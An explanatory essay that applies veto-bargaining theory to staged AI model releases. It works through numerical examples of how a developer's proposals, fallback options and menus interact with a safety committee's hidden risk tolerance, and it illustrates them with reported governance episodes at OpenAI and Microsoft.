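# How a developer can win a safety veto-holder's approval for a staged AI model release

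## Who can block a model release, and why the developer's promises are weak

In a staged release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the developer widens the release in steps, by admitting more users, switching on more of the model's abilities or changing its safeguards, with a decision before each step. Sometimes the developer decides alone. In other cases, a safety committee of the company's board, a business partner or a government can refuse. The developer then needs that party to approve a specific proposal, and usually has to make the proposal without knowing how much risk the party will tolerate.

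Economists and political scientists call this situation veto bargaining. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out the basic framework in 1978, in which one party makes a proposal, the other accepts or refuses it, and a refusal leaves the status quo in place. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, extended it to a proposer who does not know what the other party wants and can make a new proposal after every refusal. Their examples are presidents who veto bills, search committees that put candidates to their organisations and school boards that need citizens to ratify a budget. Neither work contains a theorem about AI releases, so applying them here is an analogy that needs testing against what happens when companies submit models for review.

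### Bargaining on a scale from 0 to 1

A developer has finished a model and wants to release it to everyone with every ability switched on, but a safety committee must sign off first. The breadth of a release ranges from 0 (no release) to 1 (full release). The developer's ideal point, the breadth it likes best, is 1. The committee's ideal point is lower, and only the committee knows what it is. In this simplified example, the committee can be one of two kinds, which bargaining theorists call types. A cautious committee has an ideal point of 0.4, which might mean access for a few hundred vetted organisations. A permissive committee has an ideal point of 0.75, perhaps a public release with the most dangerous abilities locked.

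Both parties have single-peaked preferences, which means that each likes a release less the further it is from that party's ideal point in either direction. A permissive committee can therefore find a release too narrow as well as too broad, whereas a buyer haggling over a price always prefers to pay less. In Ali and colleagues' simplest example, each party's loss is the distance between the release and its ideal point. Compared with no release, a committee with ideal point v gains v − |v − a| from a release of breadth a. The developer, whose ideal point is 1, gains 1 − |1 − a|, which equals a on this scale.

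| Breadth of release | Developer's gain | Cautious committee's gain | Permissive committee's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The cautious committee would accept any release up to 0.8, the level at which it is exactly as well off as with no release. The permissive committee would accept even a full release (1) if the alternative were no release. A developer that knew which committee it faced and could make one final offer would therefore propose 0.8 to the cautious committee and 1 to the permissive one. Ali and colleagues point out in their slides on the paper that such a developer would never be refused.

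This doesn't work when only the committee knows its own preferences. The permissive committee prefers 0.8 to 1, so it has a reason to act like the cautious one. If the committee rejects full release, the developer cannot tell whether it finds the proposal unacceptable or is holding out for a better one. Ali and colleagues open with a similar case, in which President Barack Obama vetoed a bill and told Congress that he would sign it once it addressed his concerns.

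Whether a committee gains by holding out depends on its patience, measured by a discount factor, δ, which is the value of agreement next period relative to the same agreement now. If the permissive committee expects an offer of 0.8 next time, waiting is worth 0.7δ to it today, while accepting full release now is worth 0.5. It therefore waits whenever δ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. A period is the gap between one proposal and the next, so if the developer can return within a week, δ will be close to 1 for almost any committee.

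An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither party can gain by changing its strategy at any point in the bargaining. When both parties are patient, the developer can't count on a plan of asking for 1 and settling for 0.8 if refused, because there is no equilibrium in which the permissive committee reliably accepts the first offer. If it did, the developer would know from a refusal that it faced the cautious committee and would immediately drop to 0.8. The permissive committee can foresee this, so it would refuse too.

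The developer is in a weak position because it can always make another offer. If it could bind itself to proposing 1 forever, the permissive committee would approve immediately, because 0.5 is better than nothing. Economists call this ability to bind one's future proposals or actions "commitment". Announcing a final offer does not provide it, because the committee knows that after a refusal the developer would rather have 0.8 than nothing. Ronald Coase made a similar argument in 1972 about a seller who can always cut the price again. However, Ali and colleagues found that under certain conditions, when the parties are patient, there are equilibria in which the proposer does almost as well as it would with commitment. There can also be equilibria in which it concedes nearly everything. The theory does not determine which equilibrium the parties reach, which depends on the norms between them.

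### Why the developer cannot simply promise

The committee also has to worry about whether the developer will keep its promises after sign-off. In the game that Ali and colleagues analyse, acceptance ends the bargaining and the agreed policy lasts forever, but nothing guarantees that a real release will stay at 0.4. The developer may sincerely promise to stay there until further tests come back. If a rival launches something comparable three months later and customers start leaving, the developer will have more to lose by keeping that promise. A committee that expects this will judge a request for 0.4 as a request for whatever release it thinks will follow.

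METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set conditions under which the company would halt a deployment, but all twelve also provide for updating the policy. A developer that has promised to halt can therefore usually revise the conditions for halting.

OpenAI, for example, has an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, that ties safeguards to the risks a model presents. In May 2026 it also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. The advocacy campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two and found the newer document narrower. By its reading, the new framework omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability, most of the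 text covers only models deployed outside the company, and third-party testing is now something OpenAI "may" arrange. The campaign, a critic of the company, sees a retreat. Even if it is wrong about that, OpenAI's promises are a problem in bargaining. Breaking the newer, shorter set exposes the company to penalties under SB 53, but the rest depend on what its leaders want when the time comes.

Some evidence suggests that those leaders face commercial pressure. The Sun Journal reported in 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to hurry through a new testing protocol so that GPT-4 Omni could meet its May launch date. The report, which relies on three anonymous sources, said the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified in May 2026 for Elon Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive,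 Sam Altman. She said the company had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Under cross-examination, she accepted that developing commercial AI products takes large amounts of computing power, though she did not think the company's mission necessarily required it.

A promise can also fail because an outsider acquires a veto over it. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, wanted the company's charter to include a pledge to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely, and to help that rival. According to Tech Brew's account of a *New Yorker* investigation, this was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained the power to veto OpenAI merging with such a rival.

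Developers do sometimes keep promises even when doing so is against their interests. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that OpenAI paused part of its training and evaluation work in 2026, when its model Astra approached the critical level of cyber capability. But the committee must decide before it can tell whether the developer will keep a promise or later revise it.

### Two meanings of staged release

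OpenAI popularised the term "staged release" in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model that it judged too risky to publish all at once. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The intervals gave the company and outside researchers time to look for misuse. At each stage OpenAI published the model's weights (its learned parameters), so anyone could keep a copy and the company could not undo the release.

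Developers now mostly use "staged release" to mean keeping the weights on their own servers and opening one model to widening groups of users, or opening more of its abilities to the same users. Astra is a recent case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) judged that the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that only certain partners received the most advanced cyber abilities. Approved customers of a programme called Daybreak got a version that helps with common defensive tasks but will not develop exploits.

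A veto-holder that approves publishing a model's weights makes a permanent decision about that version. If it approves access through the developer's servers instead, the developer could later withdraw that access, but whether the developer would do so depends on its commitment.

Astra also shows a weakness in the 0-to-1 scale. Its release varied in both who could use the model and what it would do for them. One committee might prefer a restricted version for the whole public and another the unrestricted version for fifty security firms, and neither is clearly the broader release. The theory requires both parties to order the options the same way along a single line. A developer and a committee can often meet this requirement by fixing the order of the stages in advance and bargaining only over how far to go. If they disagree about the order, the results of Ali and colleagues no longer apply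 directly.

### Whose refusal stops a release

Many people examine a model before its release, but few of them can block the release. A party is a veto-holder if its refusal stops the model from being released. In bargaining, this power matters more than the reviewer's title.

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a model release. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, would oversee model launches with the full board and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's present powers rest on commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require mitigation measures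 up to and including a halt, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business, and its chair may observe the business's board meetings but may not be a member of that board.

The clause about thresholds makes the committee a bargaining party with its own ideal point, because the committee may find a release too broad even if it passes every threshold. A reviewer who could only check whether the company had followed its rules would have no risk tolerance to conceal.

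In November 2025, Kolter told an interviewer that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but declined to say whether it had ever done so, Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2026, he testified in the Musk case that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter also said the company did not push back, according to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript. Outsiders can learn very little about how cautious the committee is from two delays with undisclosed reasons, but the delays are reasonable evidence that its objections have an effect.

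The theory does not include requests for information. In Ali and colleagues' model, the veto-holder knows its own ideal point from the start and can only accept or refuse. Kolter's committee can also postpone its answer and learn more, which may change how broad a release it wants. It is less of a problem that the committee has several members, because Ali and colleagues show that a committee can be treated as a single veto-holder, represented by its median member, as long as the proposer sees only whether a proposal passes and not how each member voted.

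Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can use its powers fully. The committee's members are part-time directors, the campaign found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff, and OpenAI has not published the contract that defines their approval right. The campaign also complained that Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also on the business's board. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since added Paul Christiano, a founder of the field of AI alignment, to its board and to the committee. He attends the business's board only as a non-voting observer.

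The Deployment Safety Board, an older body that Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly, has a more troubled record. According to Microsoft's (2023) submission to the British government's AI safety summit, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later deployment in products. Staff documented in detail the risks they had found and how they had managed them, and the board reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4. Yet Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The claim comes from the *New Yorker* investigation, as reported in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If it is right, Microsoft could release the model to the public without the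 board's agreement, so the board held no veto over that test.

A developer can also evade a safety review by misstating whether one is required. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She did not believe him, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Musk's lawyers separately contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, which is a plaintiff's allegation, not a finding. Natasha McCauley, who served on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, said the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what he told them. The theory assumes that only the veto-holder has private information, but here the developer also knows more about its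 model and procedures than the board does. A board that knows less and doubts the developer's word may refuse a proposal it would have accepted from someone it trusted.

Outside evaluators test models and report what they find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gives them early versions of its models, sometimes without safeguards, and uses the results in its deployment decisions. It does not describe any power to stop a release. Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers them payment that never depends on the result. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began placing evaluators inside its operations in November 2026. Evaluators influence a release by changing what others believe. For instance, when OpenAI was preparing its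 open-weight model gpt-oss, external reviewers' comments led it to change how it estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with the model. A developer that wins over its evaluators has useful evidence for the committee, but it still needs the committee's sign-off.

It is harder to say whether governments can block a release, because their powers differ by country and by when they apply. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that US officials had looked at Astra and asked for no changes. The framework behind that review is voluntary and expressly disclaims any role in approving models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), although the government did intervene in the releases of Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026. The European Commission's own evaluation powers begin only once a model is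 on the market. An authority that can order a stop only after launch can block the later stages of a release but not the first.

A government can also use a veto over another matter to secure safeguards on model releases. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was reviewing OpenAI's corporate structure, not a particular model. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it proposed a plan that kept the nonprofit in charge. Jennings then negotiated terms for months before declaring that she had no objection. The terms she secured included the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release.

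## Establishing what happens if approval is refused

A veto-holder compares a proposed release with the fallback, which is what will happen if it refuses. Bargaining theorists call this the status quo or the reversion point. In the earlier example, the safety committee's fallback was no release. A real refusal might only postpone the release or leave the model in use inside the company, which would change the range of proposals the committee would accept. The developer therefore needs to establish the fallback before drafting a proposal.

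### One proposal, with known preferences

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will pass. The official knows every voter's preferences and puts one proposal to a single majority vote. If it fails, a fallback spending level fixed by law takes effect. Each voter votes yes if the proposal is at least as good for them as the fallback, and no otherwise. Voters cannot hold out for the budget they like best, because only the official can put a budget on the ballot.

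The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a single veto-holder. Suppose a committee has an ideal point v and the fallback is a narrower release, s. If the committee refuses, the outcome is v − s away from what it wants. If it accepts a release of breadth a, the outcome is |v − a| away. It therefore accepts when

|v − a| ≤ v − s.

If a release is narrower than v, this means a must be at least s. If it is broader, a − v can be at most v − s, so a can be at most 2v − s. The committee therefore accepts anything from s to 2v − s, a range centered on its ideal point, v.

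Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, state this rule for a president deciding whether to veto a bill. The rule doesn't require losses to grow linearly with distance from the ideal point. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) uses losses that grow with the square of the distance and gets the same limit, twice the ideal point when the fallback is 0. But the rule does require losses to be the same in both directions. If a committee's ideal point were 0.4, the fallback were 0, and it minded a release being too broad twice as much as too narrow, it would reject anything broader than 0.6.

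With symmetric losses, the rule gives 2 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.8, the same limit as in the earlier example. The committee would refuse a proposal of 0.81, leaving no release, while a proposal of 0.79 would give up breadth that the committee was willing to allow. At 0.8 the committee is indifferent between approving and refusing, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. This assumption barely changes the result, since the developer could propose slightly less than 0.8.

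In this model, the veto cuts the release from 1 to 0.8 even though the committee never uses it. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can judge a veto's strength by how often its holder uses it. The two formal delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has requested are therefore poor evidence that its veto is weak. The committee in the example also gains nothing from the agreement. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) observes that a veto-holder does worst when the proposer knows its preferences completely, so a committee has good reason to keep its ideal point private.

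### How the fallback changes the answer

Romer and Rosenthal mainly found that a worse fallback lets the proposer get more. In Oregon, school districts could raise an amount based on their 1916 spending without holding a vote. The model predicts that, other things equal, districts where that amount is low will spend more, because a no vote would leave their schools with a nearly empty budget. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal warned that making agencies justify their budgets from zero might increase spending. Cameron and McCarty's review reports systematic support for predictions of this kind across a variety of political institutions, but no comparable test exists for AI releases.

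For a committee with an ideal point of 0.4, raising the fallback from 0 to 0.2 lowers the limit on what it will approve from 0.8 to 0.6. In a staged release, an approved stage can become the fallback for the next proposal, so approving one stage can lower the limit for the next.

The fallback does not have to be a point on the release scale. Romer and Rosenthal's proof depends on how much the voters like the fallback, regardless of its level of spending. If d is the fallback's value to the committee relative to no release, the committee's limit is 2v − d. The values of d in this table are illustrative and assume a committee with an ideal point of 0.4.

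| What refusal leads to | Worth to the committee (d) | Broadest release it accepts | Who bears the cost of each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, then another proposal | 0 | 0.8 | Mainly the developer |
| Delay that also hurts the committee | −0.1 | 0.9 | Both |
| Indefinite shelving | 0 | 0.8 | Mainly the developer, with no end date |
| Internal use that the committee finds useful | 0.1 | 0.7 | The developer, but less |
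| Internal use that the committee finds dangerous | −0.1 | 0.9 | The developer, but less; the committee bears the risk |
| Current release stays at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | The developer, which keeps its current users |
| Recall that disrupts users | −0.1 | 0.9 | The developer and its users |

*Rethinking Political Bargaining* (Primo, 2002) found that when refusal only means delay, a veto-holder can't extract concessions by waiting if the proposer knows its preferences. The outcome was the same with unlimited proposals as with one, however patient either party was. A committee that turns down 0.8 goes without a release for a month and is then offered 0.8 again, which is worth no more to it than having no release. Waiting can help the committee only if the developer is unsure of the committee's ideal point, as it was in the earlier example.

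Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, argues that the more patient party gets the better deal. But his buyer and seller exchange offers and counteroffers, whereas Primo's veto-holder can only accept or refuse. OpenAI's committee falls in between because it can require mitigation measures, which amounts to a counteroffer. A developer in a hurry will probably have to concede more to a committee with that power.

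The revenue a developer loses to delay does not enter the committee's comparison, so the limit stays at 0.8. The limit rises only if delay also hurts the veto-holder. If the veto-holder is a business partner that had planned to sell the model, for example, it loses sales each week it withholds approval. If those losses add up to 0.1 on the scale, it will accept a release of up to 0.9.

Indefinite shelving gives the same limit as delay in the simple model, but it is riskier for a developer that doesn't know the committee's preferences, because the developer cannot come back with a narrower proposal. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes bargainers who settle because time is valuable to them from those who settle because the talks might break down. A developer facing delay should work out what each week without agreement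 is worth to both sides, while one facing shelving should work out what each side would have left if the talks failed for good.

Internal use gives the developer what Muthoo calls an inside option, a benefit it enjoys while the parties disagree. His example is a seller who can live in her house while she waits for a good price. Similarly, a developer whose own engineers are using the model is under less pressure to release it. If the committee worries that a powerful model is running internally with little outside scrutiny, it will find refusal less attractive and may accept a broader release.

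Recalling a model already on the market, as happened in June 2026, hurts people who have come to rely on it. A committee that minds this disruption may consider recall worse than never having had the model, and so accept a broader release to avoid it. If the committee can only block expansion, the current release is the fallback. If that release is already at 0.5, above the committee's ideal point, the committee will refuse anything broader, and the developer's best choice is to keep the current release. Once the developer has published the model's weights, refusal cannot return the fallback to 0.

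### When several parties must approve

Under majority rule, the developer usually needs to satisfy the median member, who has as many colleagues on the cautious side as on the permissive side. For this to hold when the developer doesn't know the members' preferences and can make repeated proposals, Ali and colleagues require that the developer cannot see individual votes, which would reveal more than a single veto-holder's refusal. They also require that the committee have an odd number of members, who decide by simple majority and know one another's ideal points.

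The last condition is that, for any two prospects, the members who prefer one must all have more cautious ideal points than the members who prefer the other. This must hold even when the prospects are uncertain or are agreements reached at different times. The condition is met if each member's loss grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal point. Since all the members expect the same thing to follow a refusal, everyone on at least one side of the median member votes the same way as the median member, and together they form a majority. So for every equilibrium with the median member as sole veto-holder, there is a committee equilibrium with the same outcome, although the committee might also have others.

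Suppose three approvers have ideal points of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.75, the fallback is 0, and the developer knows all this. The broadest releases they would accept, their limits, are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The third limit is 1 because no release can be broader than full release. Under majority rule, the developer proposes 0.8 and wins the votes of the second and third approvers. If each approver can block the release alone, the developer has to propose 0.6, the limit of the most cautious approver. Adding a fourth approver with a veto would change the proposal only if that approver's limit was below 0.6.

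Separate reviews in sequence can have the same effect as giving each approver a veto. Microsoft (2023) said that after its joint review with OpenAI, it ran its own safety review of the model as deployed in a product. If either review could stop the product, the product would have to meet the stricter standard.

It is safer to rank approvers by the broadest release each would accept than by their ideal points. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, three voters decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge. As the old bridge gets better, the voter whose support the official needs changes several times and isn't always the one with the middle ideal point. The same can happen with the three approvers above. If the one at 0.4 minds excessive breadth three times as much as excessive caution, that approver's limit falls to about 0.53. The approver at 0.3, whose limit is 0.6, then decides a majority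 vote, while the one at 0.4 becomes the hardest to satisfy if each has a veto.

When the proposer doesn't know the voters' preferences, the number of acceptances required also affects how much the theory can predict. Evdokimov (2022) studied voters who can talk to one another and a proposer who can revise a rejected proposal. If one acceptance is enough, there is a single equilibrium outcome. If the proposer needs two or more, its expected payoff can fall anywhere within a range. A developer that needs several approvals therefore can't rely on the model to work out exactly what to propose.

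### Checking the fallback in practice

The developer and the veto-holder should both find out who can put the model in front of users and whether that party needs the veto-holder's agreement, because formal authority to refuse does not guarantee that refusal stops the release. Microsoft, for example, reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the joint safety board, though the facts are partly disputed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that Microsoft had denied a former OpenAI researcher's claim that some employees believed it had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. That denial was about testing, so it does not settle whether the board gave its clearance. If a partner would go ahead with a full release anyway, refusal is worth −0.2 to a committee with an ideal point of 0.4, and its limit rises to 1, so it might as well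 approve whatever the developer proposes.

The length of a hold also matters, because some veto-holders can stop a release only for a fixed period, after which the developer may release the model in full. If the hold is long enough that the committee gives the later release half the weight of an immediate one, refusal is worth −0.1 and the committee's limit is 0.9. If the hold lasts only a few weeks, the limit will be close to 1 for any reasonably patient committee. A short hold may still be useful for gathering evidence, but it gives the committee little power over the terms.

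A developer may also be able to go elsewhere, perhaps to another business partner or another country. In Muthoo's account, an outside option helps a bargainer only if it is better than the deal already available. A seller who can expect £60,000 for her house gains nothing from a rival offer of £59,000. In veto bargaining, a mediocre alternative can hurt the developer. Suppose that after a refusal it would release the model through another partner at a breadth of 0.5. A committee with an ideal point of 0.4 prefers that to any broader release, so it will approve nothing above 0.5. Without the alternative, the developer would have got 0.8.

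This argument depends on the committee caring about the model's release wherever it happens. A national regulator concerned only with its own territory might count a release abroad as no release, and its limit would still be 0.8. The developer would then gain by going abroad only if it valued the release it could achieve there more than a release of 0.8 at home.

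## Choosing between a menu, a single offer and step-by-step concessions

The limits worked out so far assume that the developer knows the committee's ideal point. When it doesn't, the developer can make one final offer, let the committee choose from a menu of terms, or start with a broad release and concede a little after each refusal. This choice is harder because the committee may reject terms it likes.

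### Refusing terms that are better than nothing

As in the earlier example, a permissive committee may refuse a full release even though it prefers that to no release, because it expects a better proposal later. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto.

Making concessions step by step is risky if a refusal might end the talks. In Cameron and McCarty's example, the cautious type has an ideal point of 0.25 and the permissive type 0.6. The proposer asks for 1 and, if refused, proposes 0.5 unless bargaining has broken down. The permissive type gains 0.2 from the first proposal and 0.5 from the second, so it accepts the first only if the chance of a breakdown is at least 60%. If the chance is lower, it refuses, as the cautious type does.

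Strategic refusal should therefore be most common when the developer is sure to return. Cameron and McCarty make this argument about legislation, where important bills have powerful backers who will revive them after a veto, while minor bills rarely come back. In their model, presidents veto important bills more often, and Congress concedes less each time. A developer's flagship AI model is like an important bill because the committee will expect it to return after a refusal. A real deadline makes strategic refusal less likely, because a committee that expects no further proposal gains nothing by refusing acceptable terms.

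A committee that reviews a series of AI models may also reject one to influence later proposals. In a model by Nolan McCarty, described in the same review, a moderate president vetoes a bill on one issue so that Congress will think he is extreme when it drafts a bill on the next. Congress can foresee this and may concede more early in his presidency to discourage such vetoes. By the same logic, a developer might benefit from conceding more on the first AI model it brings to a new committee, when a reputation for caution is most valuable to the committee.

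### One offer to an unknown committee

Suppose the committee's ideal point, v, could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the fallback is no release, and the developer thinks ideal points near the middle are the most likely. The probability density of v is 4v up to 0.5 and 4(1 − v) above that, so it rises in a straight line from zero to a peak at 0.5, then falls in a straight line back to zero. As before, the developer's payoff is the breadth of the release.

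If the developer makes one final offer of breadth a, the committee accepts when its ideal point is at least a/2. The chance that the ideal point is lower than that is a²/2, so the developer's expected payoff is

a(1 − a²/2) = a − a³/2.

The developer's expected payoff is highest when 1 − 3a²/2 = 0, which gives a = √(2/3), or about 0.816. The committee then accepts with probability 2/3, and the expected payoff is 0.544. The other third of the time there is no release, although almost any committee would have preferred a narrow release to none.

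### What a veto threat can reveal

The developer might ask the committee what it wants. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) analyses a game in which the veto-holder speaks first, the proposer then makes a single proposal, and the veto-holder accepts or vetoes it. The veto-holder's opening statement doesn't bind either side or directly affect their payoffs.

A committee cannot credibly state its exact ideal point. If the developer believed whatever a committee said, every committee would understate its ideal point to get a narrower proposal, so the developer would stop believing any of them.

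A vaguer message can be credible. In Matthews's more informative kind of equilibrium, the veto-holder reveals only which of two groups it belongs to. It either signals that it will accept the proposer's favourite outcome, which the proposer then proposes, or threatens a veto, which leads to a compromise. The most permissive veto-holders have no reason to lie, because they prefer the proposer's favourite outcome to the compromise.

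In the running example, a committee prefers a compromise of breadth a to full release if its ideal point is below the midpoint between them, (1 + a)/2. The compromise must also be the developer's best proposal to the committees that threaten a veto. Both conditions hold when 4a² − 2a − 1 = 0, so the compromise is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.809. Only committees with ideal points above about 0.905 prefer full release. They make up about 2% of the total, and the other 98% threaten a veto.

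Nearly every committee makes the threat, so the developer learns very little from it. The proposal falls only from 0.816 to 0.809, and the developer's expected payoff rises only from 0.544 to 0.548. About 48% of committees are bluffing, meaning they threaten a veto but would accept full release if the only alternative were no release. Statements of willingness are rare and worth much more to the developer than threats.

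Matthews noted the irony that, in this equilibrium, the veto-holder only ever vetoes the compromise. A committee that promises to accept full release does so, but one that has made a threat may have an ideal point below 0.405, in which case it also refuses the compromise of 0.809. A developer whose concession is refused therefore shouldn't assume that the committee was bargaining in bad faith. There is also always an equilibrium in which the developer ignores what the committee says.

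Threats would be more powerful if backing down carried a penalty. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) describes a model by Daniel Ingberman and Dennis Yao in which a president suffers a penalty for signing a bill he has publicly promised to veto. Suppose a committee with an ideal point of 0.4 announces that it will approve nothing above 0.5. Anything broader is worth less than 0.3 to it, so if the penalty for breaking its word is 0.3, it will refuse and the developer will have to propose 0.5. Without the announcement, a developer that knew the committee's preferences would have got 0.8. A safety committee might create such a penalty for itself by publishing a clear limit that outsiders could check.

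### A menu with a floor

The developer can let the committee choose from a menu instead of asking what it wants. In the earlier two-type example, the menu could be 0.5 and 1. The cautious committee, with an ideal point of 0.4, would take 0.5. The permissive committee, with an ideal point of 0.75, is equally far from both options and could take 1. If the developer thinks the committee is more than 60% likely to be permissive, it does better with this menu than with a single offer of 0.8.

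Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, worked out the best menu when the veto-holder's ideal point can take any value in a range. The proposer never loses by including its own favourite, 1, since any veto-holder who switches to it would otherwise have chosen something the proposer likes less. Under fairly general conditions, the best menu contains everything from a floor, c*, up to 1. The veto-holder may choose any of these terms or refuse them all.

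If the developer removes every option between 0.4 and 0.6, a committee with an ideal point of 0.45 moves down to 0.4, which hurts the developer, and a committee at 0.55 moves up to 0.6, which helps it. If higher ideal points are less likely than lower ones, more committees move down than up, and the developer should keep the options. If higher ideal points are more likely, removing the options raises the average breadth of the release. In the running example, ideal points become more likely up to 0.5 and less likely after that. The menu therefore has a floor, because the developer gains by leaving out narrow releases, but it has no gaps among the broad ones.

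For a floor c of at least 0.5, committees below c/2 refuse, those between c/2 and c take the floor, and those above c choose their own ideal points. Adding up the payoffs gives

W(c) = 2/3 − c + 2c² − 7c³/6.

Setting the slope to zero gives 7c² − 8c + 2 = 0, and the root in this range is c* = (4 + √2)/7, or about 0.773. About 30% of committees refuse, 60% take the floor and 10% choose something broader. The developer expects 0.550, only slightly more than the 0.544 from the best single offer. But no committee is worse off with the menu than with the single offer, and many are better off, because the menu's floor is below the single offer of 0.816 and the most permissive committees can choose broader terms they prefer.

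Ali and colleagues show that the developer cannot do better by bargaining over time than by offering the best menu. Even if it could commit to any sequence of proposals, menus and conversations, it could not expect more than 0.550 here. Their proof replaces a delayed agreement with a lottery between the same agreement made immediately and no release, which each party values as much as the delayed agreement. The developer could therefore offer an equivalent of any bargaining plan at the outset.

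A menu of this shape is best if the density has a single peak and the developer's payoff rises in proportion to breadth, as in the example. It is also best if the developer's loss grows with the square of the distance from full release and the density is log-concave, a stricter condition that the normal and uniform distributions satisfy. If the developer thinks the committee is probably either very strict or very relaxed, the best menu may instead consist of a range of narrow releases and full release, with nothing in between.

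Kartik and colleagues also found that a more risk-averse developer sets a lower floor, because it is more worried about ending up with nothing, while a developer that becomes more confident that the committee is permissive sets a higher one. A committee with a reputation for permissiveness therefore gets fewer options, so it has another reason to hide how permissive it is.

In a model release, the options could be deployment plans with different user groups and safeguards. In the example, the committee turns down every plan 30% of the time, and the menu works only if the developer really will abandon the release when that happens. Otherwise the committee can refuse and wait for the developer to add a narrower plan.

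### Why the developer keeps conceding

Coase's argument about sellers explains why this is so hard to avoid. Suppose a seller can supply something at no cost, and a buyer values it at either £100 or £40. If the seller thinks the higher value is 80% likely, a final price of £100 would bring in £80 on average, twice what a price of £40 would. But if the buyer refuses to pay £100, the seller will conclude that the buyer's value is £40 and cut the price. A buyer who values the item at £100 can foresee this and will wait, unless the delay matters more to them than the lower price.

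The Coase conjecture holds that when the seller can make offers indefinitely and both sides are patient, the price is close to the buyer's lowest possible value almost from the start. Economists proved versions of it in the 1980s. In these models, the price falls over time and the buyers with the highest values always buy first, which is called skimming. Ali and colleagues cite an exception from Simon Board and Marek Pycia, who found that a seller can hold its price if buyers have an alternative to buying from it. Buyers with low values leave at once, so the seller has no reason to cut the price for them.

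A developer that tries to stop at a floor of 0.773 has the same problem as the seller. If everyone behaved as they would with a binding menu, a refusal would show that the committee's ideal point was below about 0.387. The developer would then do better by proposing a narrower release than by refusing to concede, which would get it nothing. A committee with an ideal point of 0.5 would gain 0.227 by accepting 0.773, but 0.5 from a later proposal of 0.5. It will therefore refuse 0.773 unless the delay would destroy more than half the value of the better agreement. If such committees hold out, the developer learns less from a refusal, but it still wants to concede.

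Ali and colleagues show in their second proposition that a skimming equilibrium exists if the most cautious possible type has an ideal point of 0 or below, or if the most permissive has one of at most 0.5. In this equilibrium, the proposer starts high and comes down, and the most permissive remaining types accept first. As the discount factor approaches 1, the proposer's payoff approaches what it would get by letting the veto-holder choose anything from twice the lowest possible ideal point (or from 0, if that point is negative) up to 1.

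When ideal points run from 0 to 1, a patient committee gets almost exactly the release it likes best. It won't accept anything noticeably broader, because a better proposal will arrive soon. Unlike a buyer, who always prefers a lower price, it has no reason to hold out for a release much narrower than its ideal point. The developer's expected payoff is therefore the average ideal point, 0.500.

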